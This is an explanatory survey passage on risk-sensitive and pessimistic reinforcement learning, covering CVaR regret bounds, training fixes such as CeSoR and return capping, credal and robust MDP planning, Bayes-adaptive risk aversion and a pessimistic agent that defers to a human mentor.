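*Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bastani, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proved the first bound of this kind. It assumes finite numbers of states S and actions A, a reset after every H steps, and a planner that can find the best CVaR policy for any given MDP. The agent estimates the probability of each next state from its counts, subtracts a margin of error from every estimate, and assigns the subtracted probability to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward at every step. It then follows the policy with the best CVaR in this optimistic model. With total returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the regret is of order √(S³AHK)/τ, up to logarithmic factors.

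This bound grows with √K, as it does for an ordinary learner, and risk aversion affects it only through the factor 1/τ. The bound also depends on the numbers of states and actions, because the agent has to estimate what follows each combination, and on the horizon, because the analysis adds up errors over the steps of an episode.

Wang and colleagues replaced the imaginary state with a bonus that lowers the estimated shortfall of rarely tried actions. They proved a bound of order √(SAK)/τ for all returns and √(SAK/τ) for continuous returns whose density stays above some minimum. Their lower bound is also √(SAK/τ), so the bound for these continuous returns can be improved only by logarithmic factors. Discrete returns are harder to analyse because the agent may never identify its target quantile. When τ is exactly 0.05, the gamble's tail ends at the boundary between −100 and 10, and the quantile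 the agent estimates from its data will keep jumping between the two however much data it collects. It is an open question whether such returns also make learning slower.

The table gives the number of episodes after which each bound guarantees an average regret of 0.01, for a task with 10 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode. It assumes τ = 0.05 and ignores constants and logarithms.

| Objective and source | Order of the regret | Episodes needed |
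|---|---|---|
| Mean return | √(SAK) | 400,000 |
| CVaR, continuous returns (Wang and colleagues) | √(SAK/τ) | 8 million |
| CVaR, any returns (Wang and colleagues) | √(SAK)/τ | 160 million |
| CVaR, any returns (Bastani and colleagues) | √(S³AHK)/τ | 320 billion |

The ratios are more informative than the absolute numbers because the omitted constants are large and real learners often do better than their guarantees. Caution multiplies the required experience by 20 in the second row and by 400 in the third. The further factor of 2,000 in the last row comes from a looser analysis, not from risk aversion.

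These bounds are useless for a robot with a camera, because it almost never sees the same image twice and S is therefore enormous. *Provably Efficient CVaR RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Zhao, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that d hidden features of each state and action determine what happens next, and that the agent has to discover these features. Its algorithm needs on the order of H⁷A²d⁴/(τ²ε²) episodes to come within ε of the best CVaR. This bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but halving τ still quadruples it, and doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 128.

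### Caution at every step

Iterated CVaR, which applies the measure again at each step, can be far more expensive to learn. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound which, with returns scaled to 1, is of order S√(HAK)/τ times the smaller of two factors:

1/√(τ^(H−1)) and 1/√w

Here w is the smallest non-zero probability with which any policy reaches any state at a given step. With τ = 0.1 and five-step episodes, the first factor is 100, so reaching the same average regret takes 10,000 times as many episodes. With ten-step episodes, it takes a billion times as many. The second factor can limit this increase. If w is 0.001, the multiplier on the number of episodes is at most 1,000, however long the episodes are.

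The growth is exponential because the adversary in CVaR's dual form can multiply the weight on an outcome by up to 1/τ at every step. A state that the van reaches, and so can practise in, only once in 10,000 episodes can therefore carry nearly all the weight in the objective. Du and colleagues construct such a task, a chain of states in which the agent moves to the next link with a small probability and otherwise drops out. The choice of action matters only at the last link. Any learner has to get there often enough to compare the actions, so the exponential growth is unavoidable on some tasks.

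This is awkward for the uses Du and colleagues have in mind, such as flying unmanned helicopters and planning medical treatment. They recommend iterated CVaR where catastrophic states are unacceptable, but their agent learns how to behave in rare, dangerous states by visiting them.

They also study the limit as τ goes to 0, where the agent maximises the lowest return that could possibly occur. The total regret then stops growing with K, because the agent needs no probabilities and can plan perfectly once it has seen every possible outcome. Although this objective is the most pessimistic in the family, the algorithm treats an outcome as impossible until it has happened. It can therefore keep choosing a dangerous action until the worst result occurs, which takes about 10,000 tries if the chance is one in 10,000.

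### The risk of an unlucky learning run

Bounds from October 2026 show a much milder dependence on τ, because they apply CVaR to something else. Bongole, Zamani and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Case Bayesian CVaR Regret Bounds for Episodic Markov Decision Processes*, consider an agent that faces a randomly drawn MDP and tries to maximise its mean return. Its total regret over K episodes depends on the draw and on luck. They bound the average regret in the worst fraction τ of such learning runs, under the least favourable prior. (Their paper writes the level as 1 − τ.)

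With returns between 0 and H, their upper bound is of order H√(SAK) · log(1/τ), and their lower bound is of order H√(AK · log(1/τ)). For a fixed number of states, the two differ in their dependence on risk by a factor of √log(1/τ), and nobody has yet closed this gap. Lowering τ from 0.05 to 0.01 raises log(1/τ) from 3.0 to 4.6, while 1/τ rises from 20 to 100. The upper bound grows this slowly because it comes from an ordinary optimistic algorithm whose guarantee already holds with high probability. The algorithm does nothing specific to avoid bad episodes. The result therefore protects a designer against an agent that happens to learn unusually slowly, but the agent may still settle on a policy that occasionally crashes.

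### Blindness to success

The regret bounds apply to agents that keep careful counts, but many practical learners store the policy in a neural network and improve it by *policy gradient*. They run a batch of episodes, then adjust the network to make the actions taken in better episodes more probable. The standard version for CVaR keeps only the worst fraction τ of each batch and discards the rest, including any episode in which the agent happened to find a better way of doing the task. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) named and analysed this problem, blindness to success, which Kim and Min try to counter with random targets.

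They demonstrated it in a maze where reaching the exit earns 16 points and each step loses 1, for up to 32 steps. The short route crosses a zone where, one time in five, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The expected loss to the guard is only 6.4 points, so the short route has the best mean return. A longer route avoids the guard and has the best CVaR at τ = 0.05.

At the start of training, about 70% of episodes reached the exit by the short route and 10% by the long one. The standard CVaR method soon learned to avoid the guard. At one point, the agent took the long route in up to half of a batch's episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%, so the method never learned from them. After about ten updates, almost all of the worst 5% were episodes in which the agent wandered without reaching the guard or the exit, and each of these had a return of −32. The method weights each episode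 by how far its return lies below the τ-quantile, so when all the worst returns are equal, every weight is zero and learning stops.

Greenberg and colleagues call such a flat stretch at the bottom of the distribution a *tail barrier*. If it covers a fraction β of returns, with β greater than τ, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

n · exp(−2N(β − τ)²)

where N is the number of episodes per batch. With N = 400, β = 0.25 and τ = 0.05, the chance of escaping in a million updates is below one in ten million. Larger batches make escape less likely, because they estimate the quantile more accurately. Starting from a policy trained for the mean does not help in the maze either, as it only encourages the short route.

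Their remedy, CeSoR, separates bad luck from bad decisions. It starts with τ = 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and lowers τ steadily to its final value over the first 80% of training. On its own, this would teach the agent the short route, so CeSoR also makes the training conditions harsher. It shifts how often the guard appears and how much it charges towards the values that produced the worst returns, and reweights the episodes to correct for the change. A fifth of each batch keeps the original conditions, in case the agent's weak points change. The agent can then learn from its successes, but only from strategies that succeed in bad conditions.

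| Method in the guarded maze | Mean return | CVaR at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for the mean | 4 | −63 |
| Standard policy gradient for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| Distributional learner trained for CVaR | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR | 2 | −7 |

CeSoR lowered mean return by two points and raised tail return by 56. The standard method, which optimizes tail return directly, did far worse on both measures. The agent failed to learn the long route when either of CeSoR's two components was removed.

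In a driving game at τ = 0.01, where the agent had to follow an erratic car, CeSoR reduced the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the other methods. It also avoided the rare collisions of the risk-neutral policy, which was trained for the mean. The standard CVaR method did worse than the risk-neutral one, even on CVaR. In a third test, the agent rented servers to handle user requests. The standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept about five and added more during a surge. CeSoR's CVaR cost was 17% lower than the standard method's, and its average cost was 33% lower.

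Greenberg and colleagues also prove that sampling directly from the tail would cut the variance of the learning signal by a factor of τ, enough to recover the efficiency lost by discarding episodes. CeSoR only approximates this sampling, and its designers must choose which conditions the training program may vary, such as the guard's price or the leading car's braking. The sampler can't produce a hazard they never thought of, such as a flooded underpass.

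### Capping good returns instead of discarding them

Mead, Costen and colleagues (2025) propose a simpler fix in *Return Capping*. They keep every episode but replace any return above a cap C with C, then maximise the average capped return. They prove that this yields the best CVaR policy if C equals that policy's value-at-risk. This works because a capped return is C minus any shortfall below C, so raising the average capped return is the same as reducing the average shortfall.

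In the maze, a successful trip now counts for C, which is still better than wandering, so the learner can tell the two apart. This fails if the cap is too low, because every return then looks the same. A designer can't set the cap exactly, since that would require knowing the best policy's value-at-risk in advance. Mead and colleagues let the cap follow the current policy's value-at-risk but keep it from falling below a minimum. The CVaR of any known policy, even one that does nothing, is a valid minimum.

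In a harder version of the maze, where the penalty for each step never stops, return capping found the long route in all six training runs. A modern policy-gradient method that learns only from the worst episodes found it in two of its six runs, settled on the short route in one and failed to reach the exit in three. The older standard method never reached the exit in its six runs. In a version of the maze with discrete squares, the modern method also succeeded consistently, but return capping needed about half as many steps.

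The choice of minimum matters more than you would expect from the proof. When Mead and colleagues set it to the best policy's value-at-risk, as in the theorem, the agent in the maze got stuck on the short route. With a much lower minimum, the agent initially earned the same capped return by either route and had time to discover the long one. In a simulated moon landing, the do-nothing minimum did not work reliably. The minimum had to be set to the CVaR of a policy trained to maximize the mean return, and training that policy took another 400,000 steps.

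### Optimism in the service of caution

An agent can also learn from less experience by choosing more carefully what to try. Keramati and colleagues use optimism for this, because finding a policy with a high CVaR quickly requires testing actions whose tails might turn out to be good.

Their bonus acts on the cumulative distribution, the curve that gives the probability of a return of x or less. After n tries of an action, the agent lowers the whole curve by c/√n, stopping at zero, where c is a constant. This moves probability from the worst returns to the highest possible return. Suppose returns range from 0 to 100, and 25 tries of an action gave 0 three times and 50 22 times. The CVaR at τ = 0.25 is 26. With c = 1, the agent moves the lowest fifth of the distribution up to 100, which removes all three zeros and raises the CVaR estimate to 50. After 2,500 tries with the same proportions,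 the agent moves only 2% of the distribution and the estimate is 30.

Early in training, the bonus can therefore remove disasters the agent has already seen from its estimate of an action. With more tries, the disasters return to the estimate, and the agent learns that the action is bad. Keramati and colleagues prove that the adjusted estimates converge when the agent evaluates a fixed policy, and that with a large enough c the estimates are unlikely to be too low. They do not prove a regret bound for an agent that is also choosing its policy.

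On a machine-replacement problem and in simulated HIV treatment, the method found good CVaR policies much faster than agents that explored by taking occasional random actions. In simulated treatment of type 1 diabetes, with settings tuned on one virtual patient, it did as well as random exploration or better on three others. The share of episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar *during learning* fell from 11.2% to 4.2% for the first of these three patients, from 2.3% to 1.4% for the second and from 3.3% to 1.7% for the third.

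The gain in safety is real, but it is a side effect. Keramati and colleagues attribute it to the agent finding a good policy sooner and so spending fewer episodes on bad ones. They distinguish their method from safe exploration and recommend their method where some outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

### One irreversible error

Wang and colleagues go further and write that low CVaR regret guarantees safe exploration, which is true only in a weak sense. With returns between 0 and 1, no episode can add more than 1 to the regret. In the task with 10 states and 4 actions, the bound √(SAK/τ) is about 2,800 after 10,000 episodes, so an agent could follow the worst possible policy in more than a quarter of them and stay within the bound.

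An agent with no CVaR regret can still have accidents. Suppose one policy wrecks the van once in 1,000 episodes, for a return of 0, and otherwise returns 0.9, while another always returns 0.8. At τ = 0.05 the first policy has the higher CVaR, 0.882, so the agent would choose it and wreck about ten vans over 10,000 episodes. A designer can discourage wrecks by lowering τ, which slows learning, or by scoring a wreck far below 0, which widens the range of returns and loosens the bounds in proportion.

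All of these regret bounds also depend on resets, which are not available after an accident such as driving a van into a river. The three-state task behind Bongole and colleagues' lower bound resembles Heaven or Hell, except that one action has only slightly better odds than the others and the agent can find that action by starting again thousands of times.

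## How can an agent plan for dangers it has never seen?

An agent that maximises CVaR can still drive into a hazard if nobody has crashed there yet. Löhr and colleagues showed this in October 2026 with a simulated car crossing a small grid. The short route takes 8 steps and passes through three hazard cells, each of which wrecks the car with probability 0.1. A 26-step detour avoids them. The car loses 1 point per step and 8 for a crash, which ends the drive, and gains 40 for reaching the goal. The detour always scores 14. The short route scores 32 without a crash, and its average of 20.4 still beats the detour even though the car crashes in about 27% of drives.

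The agents plan from a fixed set of records and do not learn while driving. The records contain 1,000 clean passes through every ordinary cell and k passes through every hazard cell, some of which end in a crash. Löhr and colleagues varied k from 1 to 50. For each value, they generated 150 sets of records and drove each agent's chosen route 1,000 times per set.

| Agent | Crash probability it assumes for a cell | What it maximises | Result |
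|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Share of recorded passes that crashed | Average reward | Crashed in about 27% of drives |
| CVaR on estimates | Share of recorded passes that crashed | CVaR at τ = 0.1 | Drove into the hazard until a crash was on record |
| Credal | The most harmful value that fits the records | CVaR at τ = 0.1 | Never crashed |

The risk-neutral agent makes no mistake by its own standard, since the short route has the better average score. The CVaR agent would take the detour if it knew the true probabilities, because the worst tenth of drives on the short route are all crashes, with scores below −10. But after a few passes without a crash, it estimates the crash probability at zero, and CVaR gives no weight to an outcome with zero estimated probability. With one recorded pass through each of the six hazard cells on the map, there is a 53% chance that the records contain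 no crash.

Rarer crashes make this worse. On a larger map with 8,126 open cells, the short route crossed twelve hazard cells, each with a 1.2% chance of a crash. The CVaR agent took that route at every k up to 67, still took it in 73% of runs at k = 90, and was safe only from k = 167. The credal agent chose the detour from the first observation.

### Keeping every hypothesis that fits

The credal agent gets its range of crash probabilities by checking how well each value fits the records. The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability of the records if that hypothesis is true, and its *relative likelihood* is its likelihood divided by that of the best-fitting hypothesis. The designer picks a plausibility level α, and the agent keeps every hypothesis whose relative likelihood is at least α. These hypotheses form its plausible set, or *credal set* if they are probability distributions.

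After k clean passes, the best-fitting crash probability is 0, which gives the records a likelihood of 1. A crash probability of p gives them a likelihood of (1 − p)^k. So p stays plausible as long as

(1 − p)^k ≥ α, or equivalently p ≤ 1 − α^(1/k)

At α = 0.05, if a cell were more dangerous than the upper limit, the car would have less than a 5% chance of making k clean passes in a row. The limit is about 0.45 after 5 clean passes and 0.06 after 50, and for large k it is close to 3/k.

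A single crash rules out p = 0, under which a crash could not happen, but most other values remain possible. With one crash in ten passes, the plausible values at α = 0.05 run from about 0.002 to 0.45.

Löhr and colleagues used α = 0.15 in the driving task, which gives an upper limit of 0.85 after one clean pass, 0.21 after eight and 0.09 after twenty. By Wilks' theorem, α = 0.15 corresponds to roughly 95% confidence when there is one unknown quantity and plenty of data, including some crashes.

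The formula also shows how much the credal agent's result depends on the design of the test. The detour has 25 cells between start and goal. After 1,000 clean passes through each, the worst plausible chance of a crash is 0.19% per cell and 4.6% for the whole route. Löhr and colleagues note that the worst case favours the detour only if its cells are well sampled. If every cell on the map had just 20 clean passes, the worst plausible chance of a crash would be 49% on the short route and 91% on the detour, because the detour is longer.

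The experiment also leaves out exploration, because someone else made the recorded passes. At k = 50, those passes include 300 trips into hazard cells and about 30 crashes. If the hazard cells had been harmless, the agent would have kept taking the detour until the records included nearly 80 clean passes through each of them.

### Choosing by the lowest average

Planning for the worst member of a set has a basis in economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, studied a decision maker who scores each option by its lowest expected utility across a set C of probability distributions. This rule is called *maxmin expected utility*. For a learning agent, C is the plausible set and the score is the *pessimistic value* of a policy, its lowest expected reward across that set.

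Suppose a depot has 100 parcels to send and two roads, exactly one of which is blocked. The evidence shows only that the chance of road A being blocked is between 0.3 and 0.7. Sending everything by either road delivers an average of 30 parcels under the least favourable probability in that range. Splitting the load equally delivers 50 whichever road is blocked, so maxmin favours the split. A manager who settled on a single probability would never strictly prefer the split, because sending everything by one of the roads would deliver at least 50 on average.

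Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from conditions on a person's preferences. One, *uncertainty aversion*, is that someone indifferent between two options is never worse off with a mixture of them, as with the split load. Another, new in their paper, is *certainty-independence*, which means that mixing two options with the same sure payment does not change which one is better. Standard expected utility theory requires this for mixtures with any option, including a gamble, and the parcel example violates that stronger condition. Roads A and B are equally good, so the condition implies that mixing A half-and-half with B is as good as mixing B with itself, which just gives B. But mixing A with B gives the split load, which is better than B.

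Anyone who meets the conditions chooses as if they had a set C, and except in a degenerate case, only one set fits their choices. The theorem does not determine which set the evidence supports, so an agent needs another method for that, such as the relative-likelihood test.

Löhr and colleagues treat maxmin as one setting of a more general rule. With τ = 1, their agent maximises its worst plausible average. With α = 1, it keeps only the best-fitting hypothesis and optimises ordinary CVaR. The driving task needs both kinds of caution, because a pure maxmin agent would avoid the hazard while it had few records but switch to the short route for its better average once it had learned the crash probability accurately.

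### Working backwards from the worst case

A journey involves many decisions, and the agent needs a worst case for all of them together. A *robust MDP* is an MDP with a set of possible transition probabilities instead of a single known one. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define its solution as the policy with the highest expected return under the least favourable model in the set. Iyengar and, separately, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how an agent can find such a policy by working backwards, as in an ordinary MDP. Their *robust Bellman equation* adds a minimum to each step:

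V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s,a) of { r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′)V(s′) }

Here U(s,a) is the set of plausible next-state probabilities for action a in state s, and the sum runs over the next states s′.

The gamble from earlier sections becomes a decision of this kind if the skid probability is unknown. Crossing the bridge gives a reward of 10 without a skid and −100 with one, while the ring road always gives 3. After ten clean crossings, skid probabilities up to 0.26 are plausible at α = 0.05. At the worst plausible probability, crossing is worth 0.74 × 10 − 0.26 × 100 = −18.6. The van therefore takes the ring road, and uses 3 as the value of reaching this junction when planning earlier parts of its trip. After 46 clean crossings, the worst plausible skid probability is 0.063 and crossing is worth slightly more than 3, so the van takes the bridge.

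An agent can start from arbitrary values and apply the equation repeatedly. *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) restates the result that each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to the equation's only solution. At γ = 0.9, 22 rounds cut the largest error to less than a tenth of its initial size.

The minimum inside the equation can take a lot of computation, depending on the shape of the set. If each probability has a lower and an upper limit, the agent first assigns every next state its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability from the worst state to the best, up to each state's upper limit. In the driving task, a late crash scores lower than an early one because the car has accumulated more step penalties. The highest crash probability is therefore not always the most harmful, so the planner checks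 both ends of the range for every cell.

### Why the set must factor by state

The robust Bellman equation treats the choice of P as a separate problem for each state and action. This is valid only if the plausible set is a product, meaning that any plausible value for one state and action can occur together with any plausible values for the others. This property is called *rectangularity*.

Suppose a route crosses two bridges. Inspectors know that one has a defect that causes a skid in one crossing out of ten and that the other is sound, but they don't know which is which. The chance of a skid on the route is 10% either way. An agent working backwards assumes that the second bridge has the defect, then assumes the same about the first, and calculates a 19% chance of a skid. To avoid the contradiction, it would have to remember at each bridge what it had assumed about the other. *Robust Markov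 Decision Processes* (2026) gives a minimal example of the same problem, in which the transitions out of two states depend on one shared number.

Allowing arbitrary links of this kind makes the problem intractable. According to *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), even computing the worst case of one fixed policy can be strongly NP-hard, which means no known algorithm stays fast on every case as the problem grows. The best policy may also have to depend on the agent's whole history. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that approximating the worst case is NP-hard too.

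Researchers mostly use two kinds of product. An *(s,a)-rectangular* set has a separate factor for each state and action. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes this as an adversary who sees the agent's action before picking the probabilities. An *s-rectangular* set has one factor per state, so the adversary must commit before seeing the action. In the depot example, if the adversary can wait to see which road a van takes, the van's worst-case probability of getting through is 0.3 whichever road it takes. If the adversary must commit first, a van that chooses its road by coin flip gets through with probability 0.5. The agent can work backwards with either kind of set.

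Setting a separate risk limit for each cell adds extra pessimism, as the two bridges show, and the effect grows with the length of the route. The 4.6% worst-case risk on Löhr and colleagues' detour assumes that all 25 cells are at their upper limits simultaneously. Each of those values has a relative likelihood of 0.15, but the combination has a relative likelihood of 0.15²⁵, which is below one in 10²⁰. Applying the same cut-off to the whole route would give a worst plausible crash probability of 0.19%, about a twenty-fifth as much. The credal agent could tolerate this exaggeration because it had 1,000 clean passes per cell. With less data, an agent may reject a safe route because of a combination of risks that it would consider implausible if it assessed the route as a whole.

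### How large should the set be?

The size of the set determines how cautious the agent is. For the bridge with a sure alternative worth 3, the table gives the highest plausible skid probability and the number of clean crossings after which the van will use the bridge.

| Plausibility level α | Limit after 5 clean crossings | Limit after 50 | Crossings before the van uses the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
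| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.014 | 11 |
| 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.037 | 29 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.058 | 46 |
| 0.001 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 106 |

A smaller α makes the van more cautious. The required number of crossings grows with log(1/α), so making α fifty times smaller, from 0.05 to 0.001, only a little more than doubles it. The stakes matter more. If a skid lost the van 10,000 points instead of 100, it would need about 4,300 clean crossings at α = 0.05.

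The van never makes the first crossing itself in any row of the table. With no data, every skid probability up to 1 is plausible, so the bridge looks disastrous and the van avoids it, which produces no new data. A pessimistic agent with a safe alternative can stay in this loop forever unless someone else crosses and provides the data.

There are other ways to decide how large the set of models should be. Nilim and El Ghaoui chose a set that is very likely to contain the true probabilities, according to *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* by Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) has a single parameter that controls how many world-models it considers. Many robust learners instead use a ball, which contains every model within a certain distance of one reference model. *Q-Learning under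 Finite Model Uncertainty* (2024) argues that a ball doesn't let the designer control exactly which alternatives count as plausible. A ball large enough to include one realistic storm scenario may also include many absurd scenarios at the same distance. The paper instead uses a finite list of models, which is easier to control but covers only the scenarios that somebody thought to write down.

### When the worst case takes over

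The most pessimistic agent ignores probabilities and plans for the worst possible outcome. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) presents an algorithm for this, called Q̂-learning. After each step, the agent adds the reward it received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state. It compares the result with its stored value for the action it took and keeps the smaller number, so a stored value can fall but never rise.

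Choosing the policy with the best worst case can be sensible. In an example from Heger that García and Fernández reproduce, one policy returns 311 + 2γ on average but 44 + 2γ at worst, while another always returns 310 + 2γ. The second policy gives up one point on average but avoids the risk of returning 266 less.

Gaskett tested Q̂-learning in 2003 in a simulated cliff world where actions had uncertain results. García and Fernández report that the agent was extremely pessimistic, which could do more harm than good, and did not reach the goal. Gaskett also tried a compromise in which the agent values the next state by a weighted mix of its best and worst actions. With equal weights, the agent was about as pessimistic as before but reached the goal in some cases.

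This is a single test in a toy world, but the problem is general. If every road carries some chance of a skid, however small, then every trip has the same worst outcome. Judging trips only by that outcome gives no reason to choose a wide, dry road over an icy one, or to send the van out at all. García and Fernández add that the worst-case criterion gives full weight to severe events so rare that they may never occur.

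Gaskett's result is evidence against ignoring probabilities, but not against using plausible sets of moderate size. An agent with α = 0.05 drops the hypothesis that the bridge is deadly once enough vans have crossed safely, whereas a Q̂ value that has fallen after one unlucky crossing stays low no matter how many safe crossings follow.

### Averaging over the worst models

Under maxmin, an agent judges each plan only by the least favourable plausible model, however believable the others are. A Bayesian agent can instead use its posterior to average over the worst fraction of its models.

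*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) applies CVaR to the total return of an agent that does not know which MDP it is in. The agent treats everything it has observed as part of its current state, which turns the task into a *Bayes-adaptive MDP*. It can then plan around what it will learn along the way, for example by placing one small bet and stopping if it loses. The distribution of returns covers both the risk that the agent is in an unfavourable MDP and the risk that it has bad luck in a good one.

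Rigter and colleagues prove that the adversary in CVaR's dual form can make both bad models and bad events within a model more likely, as long as the factors by which it changes their probabilities multiply to at most 1/τ along any run. At τ = 0.1, for instance, it could make a model with a dangerous bridge five times as likely and a skid on that bridge twice as likely.

Separating models from outcomes matters when the same unknown affects several steps. Suppose the van assigns a 90% probability to a bridge being safe and 10% to it having a defect that causes a skid on half of all crossings. The average skid probability is 5%. A planner that uses only this average would calculate a 0.25% chance of skidding on both of two crossings. The correct figure, given these probabilities, is 2.5%, because a defect present on the first crossing is still there on the second.

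Rigter and colleagues' betting game shows the effect of this mistake. The player starts with 10 units and bets in six rounds at fixed odds, which are unknown but probably favourable. At τ = 0.03, a planner that used the average odds lost everything in its worst 3% of games because it underestimated the chance of losing repeatedly. The Bayes-adaptive planner kept 9.98 units in its worst 3% of games by betting almost nothing. Its mean over all games was 10.00, about a sixth of the risk-neutral planner's 59.36. At τ = 0.2 it did bet, and averaged 20.09 in its worst fifth of games and 46.84 overall.

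In a second test, a car had to reach a destination through a network of highways, main roads, streets and lanes whose travel times were unknown at the start. Higher scores mean faster trips.

| Planner in the road network | Mean return | CVaR at τ = 0.2 | CVaR at τ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 50.16 | 21.46 | 5.56 |
| CVaR on the average model, set to τ = 0.2 | 36.64 | 20.42 | 4.20 |
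| Rigter and colleagues, set to τ = 0.2 | 38.33 | 27.76 | 18.91 |
| Rigter and colleagues, set to τ = 0.03 | 29.56 | 25.41 | 23.51 |

The planner that applied CVaR to the average model lost more than a quarter of the mean return without improving the tail. A policy-gradient learner scored 23.92 at τ = 0.03, slightly better than the Bayes-adaptive planner, but its 24.70 at τ = 0.2 was worse than the planner's result.

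The tests favoured the method because Rigter and colleagues drew the true MDP for each of the 2,000 trial runs from the agent's own prior, which made the agent's beliefs correct on average. The method is also slow. It searches a tree of possible futures against the adversary, and it needed about four minutes of computation for a drive planned over ten steps. Its claim to optimality is flawed because the planner uses Chow and colleagues' shortcut of tracking the risk level. Hau and colleagues' counterexample to that shortcut applies here, since a known MDP is a Bayes-adaptive MDP with no uncertainty about the model. The scores in the table are measured returns, so they don't depend on that claim.

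*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the posterior differently. At each Bellman update, its agent computes the average value of the next state under each model, then takes the CVaR of those averages across models. The penalty shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has tried the action. Because the agent averages over chance outcomes within each model, all its caution eventually disappears. In the driving task, such an agent would eventually choose the short route and crash in 27% of its drives.

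Any method based on a posterior also depends on the prior. If the van initially considers every skid probability equally likely, then after ten clean crossings the worst tenth of its posterior has an average skid probability of 0.26, about the same as the upper limit of the plausible set at α = 0.05. If the van instead starts out 99% sure that the bridge is perfectly safe and spreads the remaining 1% evenly, that average falls to 0.0008. The plausible set is the same in both cases because relative likelihood doesn't use a prior. The confident prior may well be justified, because most bridges are sound, and a plausible set ignores that knowledge. But if this bridge is an exception, the confident prior leaves the van with almost no caution.

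### Dangers outside every hypothesis

In another simulation, Löhr and colleagues came closer to testing a danger the agent had never seen. Patients are healthy or have flu or sepsis, and the agent can send them home, treat them for flu or admit them to intensive care. The penalty is 20 for sending a septic patient home and 8 for admitting a healthy one. One group of septic patients has unusual features, and the training data contain only about six of them. The agent builds its credal set from training cases that resemble the current patient, so the set is wide when there are few such cases.

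Compared with a risk-neutral network, this agent cut the average cost of the worst tenth of decisions from 10.2 to 6.7, but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. When Löhr and colleagues removed all the unusual septic patients from the training data, the agent's tail cost rose only to 6.9. In that case, a network trained to minimise CVaR did as badly as the risk-neutral one. Both the decision rule and the shape of the credal set mattered. With sets built from the disagreement among ten networks, the same rule sent nearly every patient to intensive care, at about three times the mean cost.

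The agent could guard against the missing cases because its list of conditions included sepsis, with a penalty assigned, and it had seen other septic patients. In the driving task, too, every cell had a crash probability from the start and the agent knew the penalty for a crash, so it knew to plan for crashes even though it did not know how often they happened.

Lowering α brings back hypotheses that the data had made unlikely, but it cannot add a kind of accident that the designer left out. The formula for the skid probability, for example, assumes that every crossing carries the same risk. After fifty crossings without a skid in July, the upper limit falls to 6%, and the van will still apply that limit in January because none of its hypotheses makes the risk depend on ice.

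Even an agent that looks for similar cases would misjudge the flooded underpass. It would treat thousands of uneventful drives on smooth, dark road as evidence that the water is safe, so its credal set would be narrow. A designer could widen the class of hypotheses until it includes a world where such surfaces destroy vans. But a class that wide also includes worlds where driving on the ring road or staying parked destroys them. If the van cannot rule those out, all its actions have the same worst case, and it is no better off than Gaskett's agent at the cliff.

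## What does an agent do that assumes the worst and defers to a mentor?

A self-driving van can let an on-call human driver choose what to do when every action, even staying parked, has the same worst case. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter, describes an agent that defers to a mentor in this way and proves two main results about it. If the agent is pessimistic enough, it will probably never be the first to cause a given event, even if nobody has told it that the event is bad. In the long run, it also does at least as well as its mentor, while consulting the mentor less and less.

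The agent is a mathematical ideal with unlimited computing power. Its world never resets and may contain traps, and what happens next may depend on the whole history. The agent starts with a prior over a possibly infinite list of world-models, which must include the true one, and a second prior over the policies the mentor might be following. It updates its beliefs about the world after every step, but updates its beliefs about the mentor only after steps on which the mentor acted. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and values use the same scale, so a policy that earns 0.6 at every step has a value of 0.6.

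### Planning for the worst of the likeliest worlds

At each step, the agent ranks its world-models by posterior and takes them from the top until their combined share of belief exceeds β, the pessimism level. These models are its plausible set, and its own plan is the policy with the highest pessimistic value across them:

max over π of { min over ν in M(β) of V(π, ν) }

Here π is a policy, ν is a world-model, V(π, ν) is the policy's value in that world, and M(β) is the set of top models. Cohen and Hutter adapted the formula from Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent, which took the best case over a set of models to explore.

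Suppose the van has three world-models left and two routes to choose from.

| World-model | Posterior | Value of the shortcut | Value of the detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |

With β = 0.85, the van needs to consider only models A and B, because together they account for 0.9 of the belief. The shortcut is worth at least 0.8 in both, so the van takes it. With β = 0.95, the van also has to consider C, where the shortcut is worth nothing, so it takes the detour. An ordinary Bayesian agent would average over the three models, value the shortcut at 0.78 and take it.

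The route changes abruptly because model C has no influence when β is below 0.9 and alone determines the choice from 0.9 upwards. The prior also has more influence here than in a plausible set based on relative likelihood, because a model with a tiny prior probability can fit the data perfectly and still stay outside M(β) unless β is very close to 1.

### Deciding when to defer

Before acting, the van also checks whether the mentor might do better. It draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, according to their posterior probabilities, and calculates X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world. The mentor chooses the next action if X is greater than Y + Z, where Y is the pessimistic value of the van's own best plan and Z is positive random noise.

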